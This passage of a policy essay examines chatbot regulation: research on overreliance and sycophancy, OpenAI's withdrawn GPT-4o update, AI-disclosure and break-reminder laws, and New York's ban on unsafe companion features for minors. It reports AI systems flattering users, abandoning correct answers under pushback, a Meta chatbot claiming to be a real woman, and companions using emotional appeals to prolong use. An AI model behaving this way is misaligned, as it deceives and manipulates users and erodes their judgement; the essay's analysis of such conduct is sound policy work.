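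Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one on Brazil, for instance, stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans lived there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People were less likely to accept these answers. Better models will presumably produce fewer such contradictions, which would leave users with fewer clues to the errors that remain.

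### Human-like cues

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends reducing human-like interface features such as typing indicators and replies that appear word by word, which make software look like a person composing a message. A rule against these features would apply regardless of topic, and compliance would be easy to check. But there is little direct evidence that removing them would help people notice wrong answers.

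There is better evidence on tone. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the consensus on Reddit judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Half of the replies sounded warm and human, and half sounded neutral and machine-like. Endorsement made people feel more in the right. Tone had no detectable effect on that feeling or on their willingness to make amends, and it modestly affected only one measure of trust.

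A rule that made chatbots sound colder could leave their influence intact. But training a model to be warm can change what it says as well as how it sounds. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that such training can make language models less accurate and more sycophantic. A regulator worried about warmth would do better to test whether a friendly model still gives correct answers than to measure how friendly it sounds.

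### Making users think first

A more demanding approach is to make people think at the moment of decision. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing* and borrowed it from medicine, where doctors use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

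Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three kinds of friction did not differ significantly in their effects.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, friction cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share who found the right one from 8% to 27%. But people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so friction restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

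Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, friction made no significant difference to accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with friction and 56% without it. On the full task, which also required the best replacement, they scored 33% with friction and 35% without it, compared with 17% for people who had no AI. As in the invented example, overreliance fell but the total score did not improve.

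Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Friction also seemed to help people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. Their success on the full task after bad advice rose from 2% to 11%, while the rest went from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. The people most inclined to take shortcuts may therefore benefit least, although both groups got better at spotting the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

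Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. In its own experiment, the benefit of warnings during the chat was less clear when users also had to write a response. These users followed manipulative recommendations 63% of the time, not significantly less than the 72% in the group without warnings. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment can't show that writing a response made the warnings less effective, but it gives regulators no reason to require one.

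A conversation also calls for more decisions than a photograph of a meal. Someone planning a trip may accept or reject dozens of small suggestions in one chat, and a 30-second wait before each would drive most people away. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

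A sensible rule would reserve friction for a few important moments, such as before a payment or advice on a drug dose. A payment is easy to define because the software has to carry out a specific action, but advice on a drug dose is harder because the software must recognise the subject from the conversation. A friction rule limited to high-stakes advice would therefore lose one of the main advantages of a design rule, which is that it doesn't depend on the topic.

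### Sycophancy as a trained default

The features discussed so far affect how people judge an existing answer, but sycophancy can also make the answer wrong. Naveed and Fain (2026) showed this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it factual questions and then had a simulated user push repeatedly for a different, often incorrect answer. With no special instructions, the model scored 59.6%. When told to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, it scored 81.9%. When told to agree with the user, it scored 8.7%.

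All three cases used the same model, so missing knowledge does not explain the 22-point gap between the first two scores. The default version switched away from answers that the model could have kept. A user who doubts a right answer and asks "Are you sure?" may therefore prompt the chatbot to switch to a wrong one, and then take its agreement as confirmation.

This default comes largely from training. After a model has learned to produce text, companies train it further to give the kinds of replies people favour, based on raters' comparisons of two replies or users' thumbs-up clicks. Naveed and Fain cite evidence that people can prefer replies that agree with them even when those replies are no more truthful. A company can therefore train a model to flatter users without intending to.

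The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how this can happen. It had made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In a second account in May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

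In OpenAI's usual checks, the update's scores on standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. A rule requiring such a test might have stopped the update, but the update would have met a rule that required only evidence of user satisfaction.

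### What flattery does to users' judgement

Cheng and colleagues measured how common sycophancy was in 11 leading models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on new work.

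The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with an AI over eight turns. Half got a model that endorsed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial systems do, and half got one that disapproved of it. Those with the flattering model afterwards rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower.

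Participants also rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They often described sycophantic models as objective or fair, although the models were only repeating the participants' own views.

The experiment compared a model that praised the user's actions with one that criticized them. It had no neutral model, so it can't show how much of the difference came from praise and how much from criticism. Nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, either. Some of those who felt more in the right may have been right, in which case their change of mind wasn't overreliance.

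*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how flattery can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In its experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind number sequences. Suppose a user believes the rule is "even numbers that rise by two", but the real rule is "any rising numbers". She asks a chatbot for another example, and it gives her 6, 8, 10 because that fits her idea.

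By Bayes' rule, each new example multiplies the odds of her idea against the real rule by

P(example | her idea) ÷ P(example | real rule).

If her rule allows 50 sequences and the real one allows 5,000 (invented figures), a sequence that fits both is 100 times as likely under hers. Two such examples multiply the odds in favour of her rule by 10,000. She wrongly assumes that the chatbot drew the examples at random from the real rule, when it chose them to fit what she had said. Random examples would soon have included a sequence like 3, 11, 40, which breaks her rule.

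Real people changed their minds much less. With an ordinary GPT model, participants' confidence rose by an average of only 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. But this form of overreliance can occur even when every example the chatbot gives is true, so a rule against inaccurate outputs would not cover it.

Warning users about sycophancy doesn't seem to protect them much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering AI. Some saw a permanent banner warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the AI slightly less and see it as less objective, but it did not reliably change how right they felt or whether they wanted to make amends, though the results don't rule out a small benefit. A plain notice that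 the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect even on trust.

### When users prefer the less accurate version

Naveed and Fain also tested their versions of GPT-5.4-mini on people. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in a second, 198 people asked for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default. The researchers had told it to stay polite, so rudeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

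The studies found no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails, but the accuracy-first version made people more likely to lose confidence in their views. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest benefits. On this evidence, though, the more accurate chatbot was clearly less popular and had no visible benefit in everyday tasks. It would help mainly when a user pushed back against a correct answer.

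A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A legal standard for every provider would remove much of that disadvantage, though users could still turn to foreign services or run a model on their own computers. This competitive disadvantage is a better reason to regulate sycophancy than to regulate the clingier goodbye messages, which already put users off.

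Some safer designs carry no such penalty. Users liked source links, so companies have their own reasons to provide them. Naveed and Fain also found that making the model more flattering than its default did not improve its ratings. A ban on extra flattery would therefore do companies little harm, but it would leave the default model's sycophancy in place.

A law could instead set a less sycophantic default that users are free to change, as Virginia's commission proposes, but people who enjoy agreement may switch back. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested this kind of choice by letting people talk to unlabeled neutral, flattering and challenging AIs and then pick one to continue with. Ibrahim and colleagues, who cite this research, report that users tend to prefer a sycophantic AI to one that pushes back.

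Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. For factual questions, a test could count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason. Personal advice has no answer key, but testers can check for consistency by describing the same quarrel from each side in separate chats and counting how often the model tells both people that they did nothing wrong. Naveed and Fain used a test of this kind from an existing benchmark.

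The consistency test does not require the government to decide who was right, and it works on any subject. It examines outputs, but it judges the model's general tendency without restricting what any single reply may say. On its own it would be easy to cheat, since a model that told every user they were at fault would pass. A regulator would also need to check that the model can still tell people they are right when they are.

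A rule could also address the cause by forbidding companies to approve an update based on user ratings alone. Banning all training on ratings would go too far, because it also makes models clearer and more useful. The narrower rule would require companies to keep records of what they rewarded and which tests they ran, and to show them to the regulator.

Another option is to change how models reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could offer several perspectives or ask questions that help users think, instead of immediately taking their side. This might keep more of what people like about a supportive chatbot, but the proposal would still need a trial that measured both users' judgement and their willingness to come back.

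### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.

The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. It would not ordinarily cover a general chatbot that someone consults at home about a medicine. It protects the overseer's judgement but gives ordinary users no equivalent protection.

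Article 14 is also weak if a company provides only awareness. The sycophancy banner made people aware of a bias without reliably reducing its influence. A trained official with time to check and the power to overrule the system may do better than a member of the public reading a banner, but Article 14 sets no maximum rate of overreliance. A regulator could make the duty more concrete by asking for evidence from user tests, including how often overseers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

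### Whether better models reduce the need for rules

As models become more accurate, general friction becomes harder to justify. If the AI in the worked example were right 95% of the time, the same friction would lower the number of correct results from about 93 to 87. If it were right only half the time, friction would raise the number from about 56 to 60. A mandatory delay that helped users of a weak model could harm users of a better one, so lawmakers should tie any such rule to measured performance or set a date to review it.

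But greater accuracy also gives people less reason to check answers, because they rarely see a mistake, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If the 95% model led users to accept 90% of its wrong answers instead of 70%, they would still accept fewer than five errors per hundred questions, compared with 14 before. The total harm would probably fall, but someone who received a wrong answer would be less likely to catch it. Over time, people may also lose the skill to work things out alone, which would lower *h* and make friction even less useful.

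Sycophancy may not decline in the same way. GPT-5.4-mini is newer than the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, yet it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on a set of opinion questions. Larger models may resist pressure better. But the model could already defend many of the answers it abandoned under pressure, and a more capable model trained on the same kind of ratings could get better at predicting what each user wants to hear. Better models therefore weaken the case for slowing everyone down, but there is still reason to test whether a chatbot gives in to its users.

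## AI disclosures and break reminders

Most state chatbot laws require companies to give users some kind of notice. An *AI disclosure* tells users that they are talking to a machine, so it can help only those who believe otherwise. A *break reminder* suggests that users stop for a while. To interrupt a habit, it must appear while they are still chatting and give them a reason to leave. Many laws put both in one message, and lawmakers do not always make clear whether they want to correct a false belief or interrupt a habit.

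### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the law covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A general assistant can qualify if it behaves like a companion. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

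The notice clause published in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell every user, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not give the opening notice more than once a day. If an interaction continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

The clause doesn't require any mention of a break. Yet the state's announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the notices under "Interrupt extended use". State lawmaker Alex Bores gave a different purpose in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), saying that people know they are talking to an AI but start treating it as human, and that an interruption can stop them from becoming attached. New York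 officials therefore expect a one-sentence notice to shorten sessions and weaken attachment, even among people who already know they are talking to an AI.

The bill as introduced in the New York State Senate required a longer message, in bold capitals, that included a statement that the companion cannot feel human emotion. The final clause omits that statement. This may have been a mistake, because users are presumably more likely to be wrong about whether a companion cares for them than about whether it is human.

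The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. It requires an operator to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is under 18, it must always make this disclosure, and at least every three hours of continuing interaction it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder has to be on "by default", so the law seems to allow users to turn it off.

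Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so Skadden suggests that companies may want to disclose even when they think most people would realise they are talking to an AI. A July 2025 version of the bill, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), would have required the opening disclosure and the three-hour repeat without limiting them to minors.

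California has already replaced the rules for minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a statute of that name, signed in September 2026, that repeals the three-hour reminder. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must repeat the AI notice periodically during long conversations and set default time limits. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) specifies that start date for the new duties but no date for the repeal. The repeal therefore appears to take effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. California would then have no required break reminder for minors for six months.

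### The other states and the EU

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve state laws on companion chatbots as of September 2026, all of which require some form of AI disclosure. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The table, based on MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, shows how often chatbots must remind users that they are talking to an AI under eleven of the laws.

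| State | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California (before Adam's Law), Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No repeat required | Every three hours |

The three-hour interval seems to have spread mainly by copying. JCOTS names seven states that modelled their proposals on SB 243, and a children's online safety bill that has passed the US House of Representatives also uses that interval.

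Washington's law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks (Mayer Brown, 2026). This is an output rule, but a disclosure is of little use without it. For example, a Meta chatbot assured a 76-year-old man that it was a real woman. Reuters reported in 2025 that the chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen.

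Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that converse with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers nearly all such systems, not just companion chatbots. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a package of amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but not this duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

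That exception resembles California's test, but guidelines from the European Commission (2026) limit it to cases where there is almost no doubt that the user is dealing with an AI. It does not cover public chatbots if this would be less obvious to children or other vulnerable users. A line in the terms and conditions does not count as disclosure, and neither does calling the system an "assistant".

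The Commission says one prominent notice is enough in most cases, partly because people stop seeing notices that appear too often. It says periodic reminders will probably be necessary for AI companions, and for children and others who may be misled or become dependent, but it sets no interval. It also wants disclosure to help people avoid overreliance and decide how far to trust an answer.

### What disclosure changes

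Disclosure can have a large effect on people who mistake a chatbot for a human. In a 2019 study, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from people or from a chatbot. The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as experienced staff. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. This supports disclosure rules for phone calls, customer service and social media accounts, where someone could easily expect a human.

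Users of companion apps usually know already that they are not talking to a human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who point to multiple studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached to them despite knowing they were not human. A notice at the start of each day gives these users no new information.

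Knowing that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive either. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some saw the text labeled as written by AI, some saw it labeled as written by a human expert, and others saw no label. Over 90% of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

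A plain AI notice also had no detectable effect on trust in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Users who know that a chatbot is a machine may still think it is accurate or impartial, and Article 50 does not require providers to tell them how often the chatbot is wrong. Disclosure is therefore unlikely to reduce overreliance much.

An AI label can make a reply less comforting, however. Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that when people described events in their lives, AI-written replies made them feel more heard than human-written ones. But people felt less heard when they were told that a reply came from AI. Participants received a single message and could not otherwise know its source, so the effect may be smaller for someone who opened a companion app on purpose.

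### Whether reminders could do harm

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders may backfire in two ways, one of which is by increasing attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder that no human is listening could therefore encourage people to confide more and become more attached.

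A 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues supports part of this argument. Participants talked to an on-screen interviewer about their health and feelings. Those who believed a computer ran the interviewer reported less fear of disclosure and showed more sadness than those who believed a person controlled it. But participants were told this before a single interview, so the study can't show whether the tenth reminder in a month would make anyone confide more.

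The other danger is that reminders could cause distress. Some people who get support from a chatbot are also sad that it isn't human, and a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. The researchers warn that in the most extreme case, a reminder might encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to leave this world to join the chatbot. They note that a young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

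Bores, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo agree that users already know they are talking to an AI. Bores expects a reminder to make users step back, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect it to make lonely users feel worse. Both reactions are plausible and might occur in different people. The two researchers do not cite a trial in which reminders harmed anyone, and they call for more research on when to send them. A useful trial would randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders among long-term users of companion apps and record their distress as well as their time in the app.

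Until then, the possible harm is a reason to be careful about timing. A three-hour timer can interrupt a conversation about a film or a bereavement. Pausing it when the user is distressed would require software to assess what the user is talking about. The permanent on-screen label that JCOTS recommends avoids this problem because it never interrupts. Users will probably stop noticing it, but it will still be there if someone becomes confused.

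### Whether people stop when prompted

Online gambling companies have used break messages for years. In a 2014 study, Michael Auer and colleagues examined a pop-up that told slot machine players they had played 1,000 games in a row and asked whether they wanted to continue. After the company introduced the message, nine times as many sessions ended at that point as before, but fewer than 1% of the players who saw it stopped. In a later study by Auer and Mark Griffiths, adding advice and a comparison with other players to the message raised the share who stopped from about 0.7% to 1.4%.

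Evidence from social media also suggests that reminders have little effect. According to internal documents quoted in a Kentucky lawsuit and reported by American public radio in 2024, TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had spent 60 minutes on the app. Their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. Teenagers had to enter a passcode to dismiss the prompt, which takes more effort than any of the state reminders requires.

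Interruptions can work better when they come before a session starts. In 2023, David Grüning and colleagues studied one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly when they open a social media app and then offers a way to back out. Over six weeks, 280 users backed out 36% of the time. They had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, so the result is weak evidence about people who want to keep going. In a separate experiment, the option to back out mattered most, while a message asking people to reflect added little.

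This last finding matters for chatbot laws, which mostly regulate the message. Neither New York's notice clause nor SB 243 requires a pause or an exit button. A company could comply by displaying a line of text while the chatbot continues its story below. It could also copy the lopsided buttons in ChatGPT's break pop-up.

A forced break may strengthen the urge to continue. In a 2016 laboratory study by Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues, students who had to stop playing computer blackjack for eight minutes reported a stronger craving to keep playing than those who had no break. Chatbot users might react similarly if a break interrupted an exciting point in a role-play.

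### How many sessions a three-hour reminder reaches

A reminder can only affect sessions that last long enough to trigger it. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest-using group averaged 6.16 minutes a day. At that average, use could have reached three hours on at most 3.4% of the group's days (6.16 ÷ 180), even if nobody chatted on the other days. The true share was certainly much lower, since most participants chatted for a few minutes at a time.

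People spend longer on companion apps. Character.AI said in 2023 that its active users spent about two hours a day on the service. That figure is a daily average, and someone who chats for an hour at lunch and another at bedtime would not see a three-hour reminder.

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose a user is equally likely to stop at any minute, however long she has been chatting, and that sessions last *m* minutes on average. The share of sessions that last at least *T* minutes is then

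e^(−*T*/*m*).

| Average session | Reach one hour | Reach two hours | Reach three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 30 minutes | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 60 minutes | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.0% |

In this model, the same percentages are also the share of total chatting time that comes after the reminder. With 30-minute sessions, total use would fall by 0.2% even if everybody stopped at three hours and did not return that day. If 1% stopped, as in the gambling studies, the reminder would cut use by about one minute in 40,000.

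Real users vary more than those in the model, and a small group chats for most of the night. A three-hour reminder reaches some of the people at greatest risk, which is the best argument for it. But those people are deeply absorbed, and the gambling studies suggest that few would stop. The reminder also misses harm that builds up slowly. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening spends 365 hours a year with it and never triggers the reminder.

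SB 243 also does not define a "continuing" interaction, so a company could argue that a ten-minute pause starts a new one and resets the time until the next break reminder.

### More useful versions

Lawmakers could easily improve the reminder by counting total time per day, showing the first reminder after an hour, and requiring a one-tap exit in the message. Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would notify users after an hour-long session, so a one-hour threshold would not be a radical demand. The TikTok evidence suggests that such a reminder might still reduce use by only a percent or two. It would mostly help people who had lost track of time and were willing to stop.

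The most useful disclosure rule is probably the one that applies when a user is in doubt. The Commission's guidelines require a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused. This would help the few companion users who are mistaken without interrupting everyone else. It wouldn't weaken the attachment of people who know they are talking to a machine.

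Adam's Law goes further for children by limiting their time instead of suggesting that they stop. The default limit will be one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change it. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). A limit should reduce use much more than a reminder would, because it does not depend on persuading an absorbed teenager to leave. But the daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can open another company's app.

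## Laws that restrict companion features and addictive design

New York's latest chatbot law directly regulates how chatbots behave during use, which time limits do not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

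The signed text of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Despite its title, it covers any generative AI system that converses and adapts to what the user says, so it probably applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. Gluck and Fryc, who track state chatbot laws, distinguish between laws on chatbots in general, companion chatbots and mental health chatbots, and New York's definition is broad enough to include all three kinds of chatbot.

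Supporters wanted the law to cover general assistants. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that backed the bill, argues in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had used chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A law limited to companion apps would not cover many of those conversations.

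The table lists the twelve features in the order of the statute.

| Unsafe feature | What the wording regulates |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions | Outputs |
| Stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure | Outputs |
| Presenting replies as its personal opinions, or making emotional appeals | Outputs |
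| Flattery or sycophancy | Outputs |
| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | Outputs |
| Using health or personal information that the user gave over twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | Memory |
| Deceiving minors about its being a machine without feelings | Outputs, through the definition of "deceptive" |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors | Whatever the attorney general adds by regulation |
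| Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Outputs |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help from professionals and adults | Outputs |
| Optimising engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | Outputs |
| Sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material | Outputs |

The law calls all twelve "design features", but nine of the definitions begin with "generate outputs". The rule on deceiving minors also concerns outputs, because the law defines deception in terms of outputs. Only the memory rule clearly regulates something else, though it still limits what information can shape a reply.

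S9051B is therefore mostly an output law. Like design rules, most of its output rules apply whatever the topic. The rule against flattery, for example, is the same whether a chatbot is talking to a child about algebra or a breakup. But an inspector can't confirm compliance before launch, because screenshots can't prove that a model never flatters anyone.

Companies can also satisfy some of these rules easily by changing a chatbot's wording. If a student asks which of two essay openings is better, the chatbot can answer "The second is clearer" instead of "I prefer the second." That may not sound like a personal opinion, but it would influence her just as much.

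The legislature dropped some of the bill's strictest parts before passing it. The January version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I", "my" or "me". It would have let injured users sue, and if a user came to harm after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company showed otherwise. Under the signed law, only the attorney general can enforce the ban. Penalties are up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order the company to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

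The rule on flattery, by contrast, became broader. The January version covered replies that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety. The final version covers all flattery, so a reply that includes "Great question!" could break the law.

The details may change again. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo, and New York governors often use such memos to record amendments legislators have agreed to make. It also mentions a news report giving a start date of 1 June 2027, which conflicts with the bill's text.

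### What the list catches and misses

The fifteen-year-old's companion would break this law if it told her that it gets lonely when she leaves, because that reply claims a human emotion and makes an emotional appeal. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the bill sponsor's memo describes similar cases, in which chatbots simulate sadness when young users abandon them.

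A companion that said it had just remembered an amazing story would probably not break New York's law, because that reply expresses no feelings and doesn't flatter the user. The rule on engagement applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, and the attorney general can add only features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The law bans the clingy farewells that put users off in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, but it probably permits appeals to curiosity, the most effective tactic.

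The list also omits most of the interface. It does not mention streaks, notifications, autoplaying voice or the exit button.

It is unclear whether one stray reply breaks the law. The definition covers a design feature that produces the banned output "at any point" in an interaction. A court could read "design feature" to mean a regular tendency of the product, or it could treat a single reply as enough. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum has raised this question. Suppose a service sends ten million replies a day to New York children and one in 100,000 contains a banned phrase. If each of those 100 replies is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $2.5 million a day.

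The memory rule could also block safety warnings. It would stop a companion from bringing up a girl's quarrel with a friend last week to draw her back into conversation. But in a Future of Privacy Forum example that Brinsa recounts, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child.

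Brinsa points out that the rule limits the use of information but does not ban storing it. The law also does not define "session". If closing the app ends a session, information about the child's allergy could become unusable after ten minutes instead of twelve hours. Because the rule covers only information "acquired from the user", a parent could perhaps keep it usable by entering it on a settings page. An exemption for safety information would be more reliable.

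The rule on emotional questions may discourage companies from letting a chatbot check on a child who seems unwell. If a teenager writes that she is giving away her belongings, the chatbot should ask whether she is thinking of hurting herself. A company could defend that question as a direct response to her message. It could also cite New York's 2025 companion law, which S9051B leaves in place and which requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. But a company worried about penalties might train its model to ask fewer questions.

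### Age checks

S9051B requires companies to give every New York user the restricted version until they have checked the user's age. A company may offer the twelve features only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not. Without the second condition, companies would have an incentive not to ask users their age.

New York's detailed rules on age checks come from the SAFE for Kids Act, a state law on social media, and are due to take effect on 25 January 2027. The rules give parents a say over children's personalised feeds and overnight alerts, and the trade group NetChoice has asked a federal judge to block them, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

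S9051B has its own requirements for any period when the state's rules are not in force, so it would not depend entirely on that case:

- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention.
- A company may accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not her word that she is an adult.
- The company must offer more than one method, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.
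- The company must delete the information immediately after the check and may not use it for anything else, unless another law requires otherwise.

If a seventeen-year-old gets past a reasonable age check, the company seems to be safe from liability until it learns her real age. This exemption is probably necessary because no check is perfect, but it means that how many children the law protects depends largely on how well the approved methods work.

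To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in New York, 100 of whom are minors. Forty of the minors give their real age when they sign up, and ten of the minors would get past an age check.

| Rule | Minors with the restricted version (of 100) | Adults with the restricted version (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict only users known to be minors | 40 | 0 |
| Restrict everyone until a check, which 60% of adults complete | 90 | 360 |
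| Restrict everyone until a check, which 95% of adults complete | 90 | 45 |

The age check protects 50 more minors whether 60% or 95% of adults complete it. For each additional minor protected, the law restricts about seven adults at the 60% completion rate and fewer than one at the 95% rate.

For adults, then, S9051B works as an off-by-default rule: the restricted features stay off until the user completes an age check. Companies will want adults to complete it, and the law does not limit how often they may ask. Willis's account of bank overdrafts suggests that companies will ask the most frequent users most often. The ban on emotional appeals gives the default some protection, because the chatbot can't tell a user who hasn't completed the check that it misses their old conversations, but a pop-up offering the full version would still be lawful.

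Some adults will refuse for good reasons. A person who asks a chatbot about an abortion or a debt may not want to prove anything about herself first, even to a company that promises to delete the proof. The law reduces this problem by requiring companies to offer an alternative to government identification, but it allows alternatives that also reveal the user's identity, such as a face scan.

### Washington, Colorado and China

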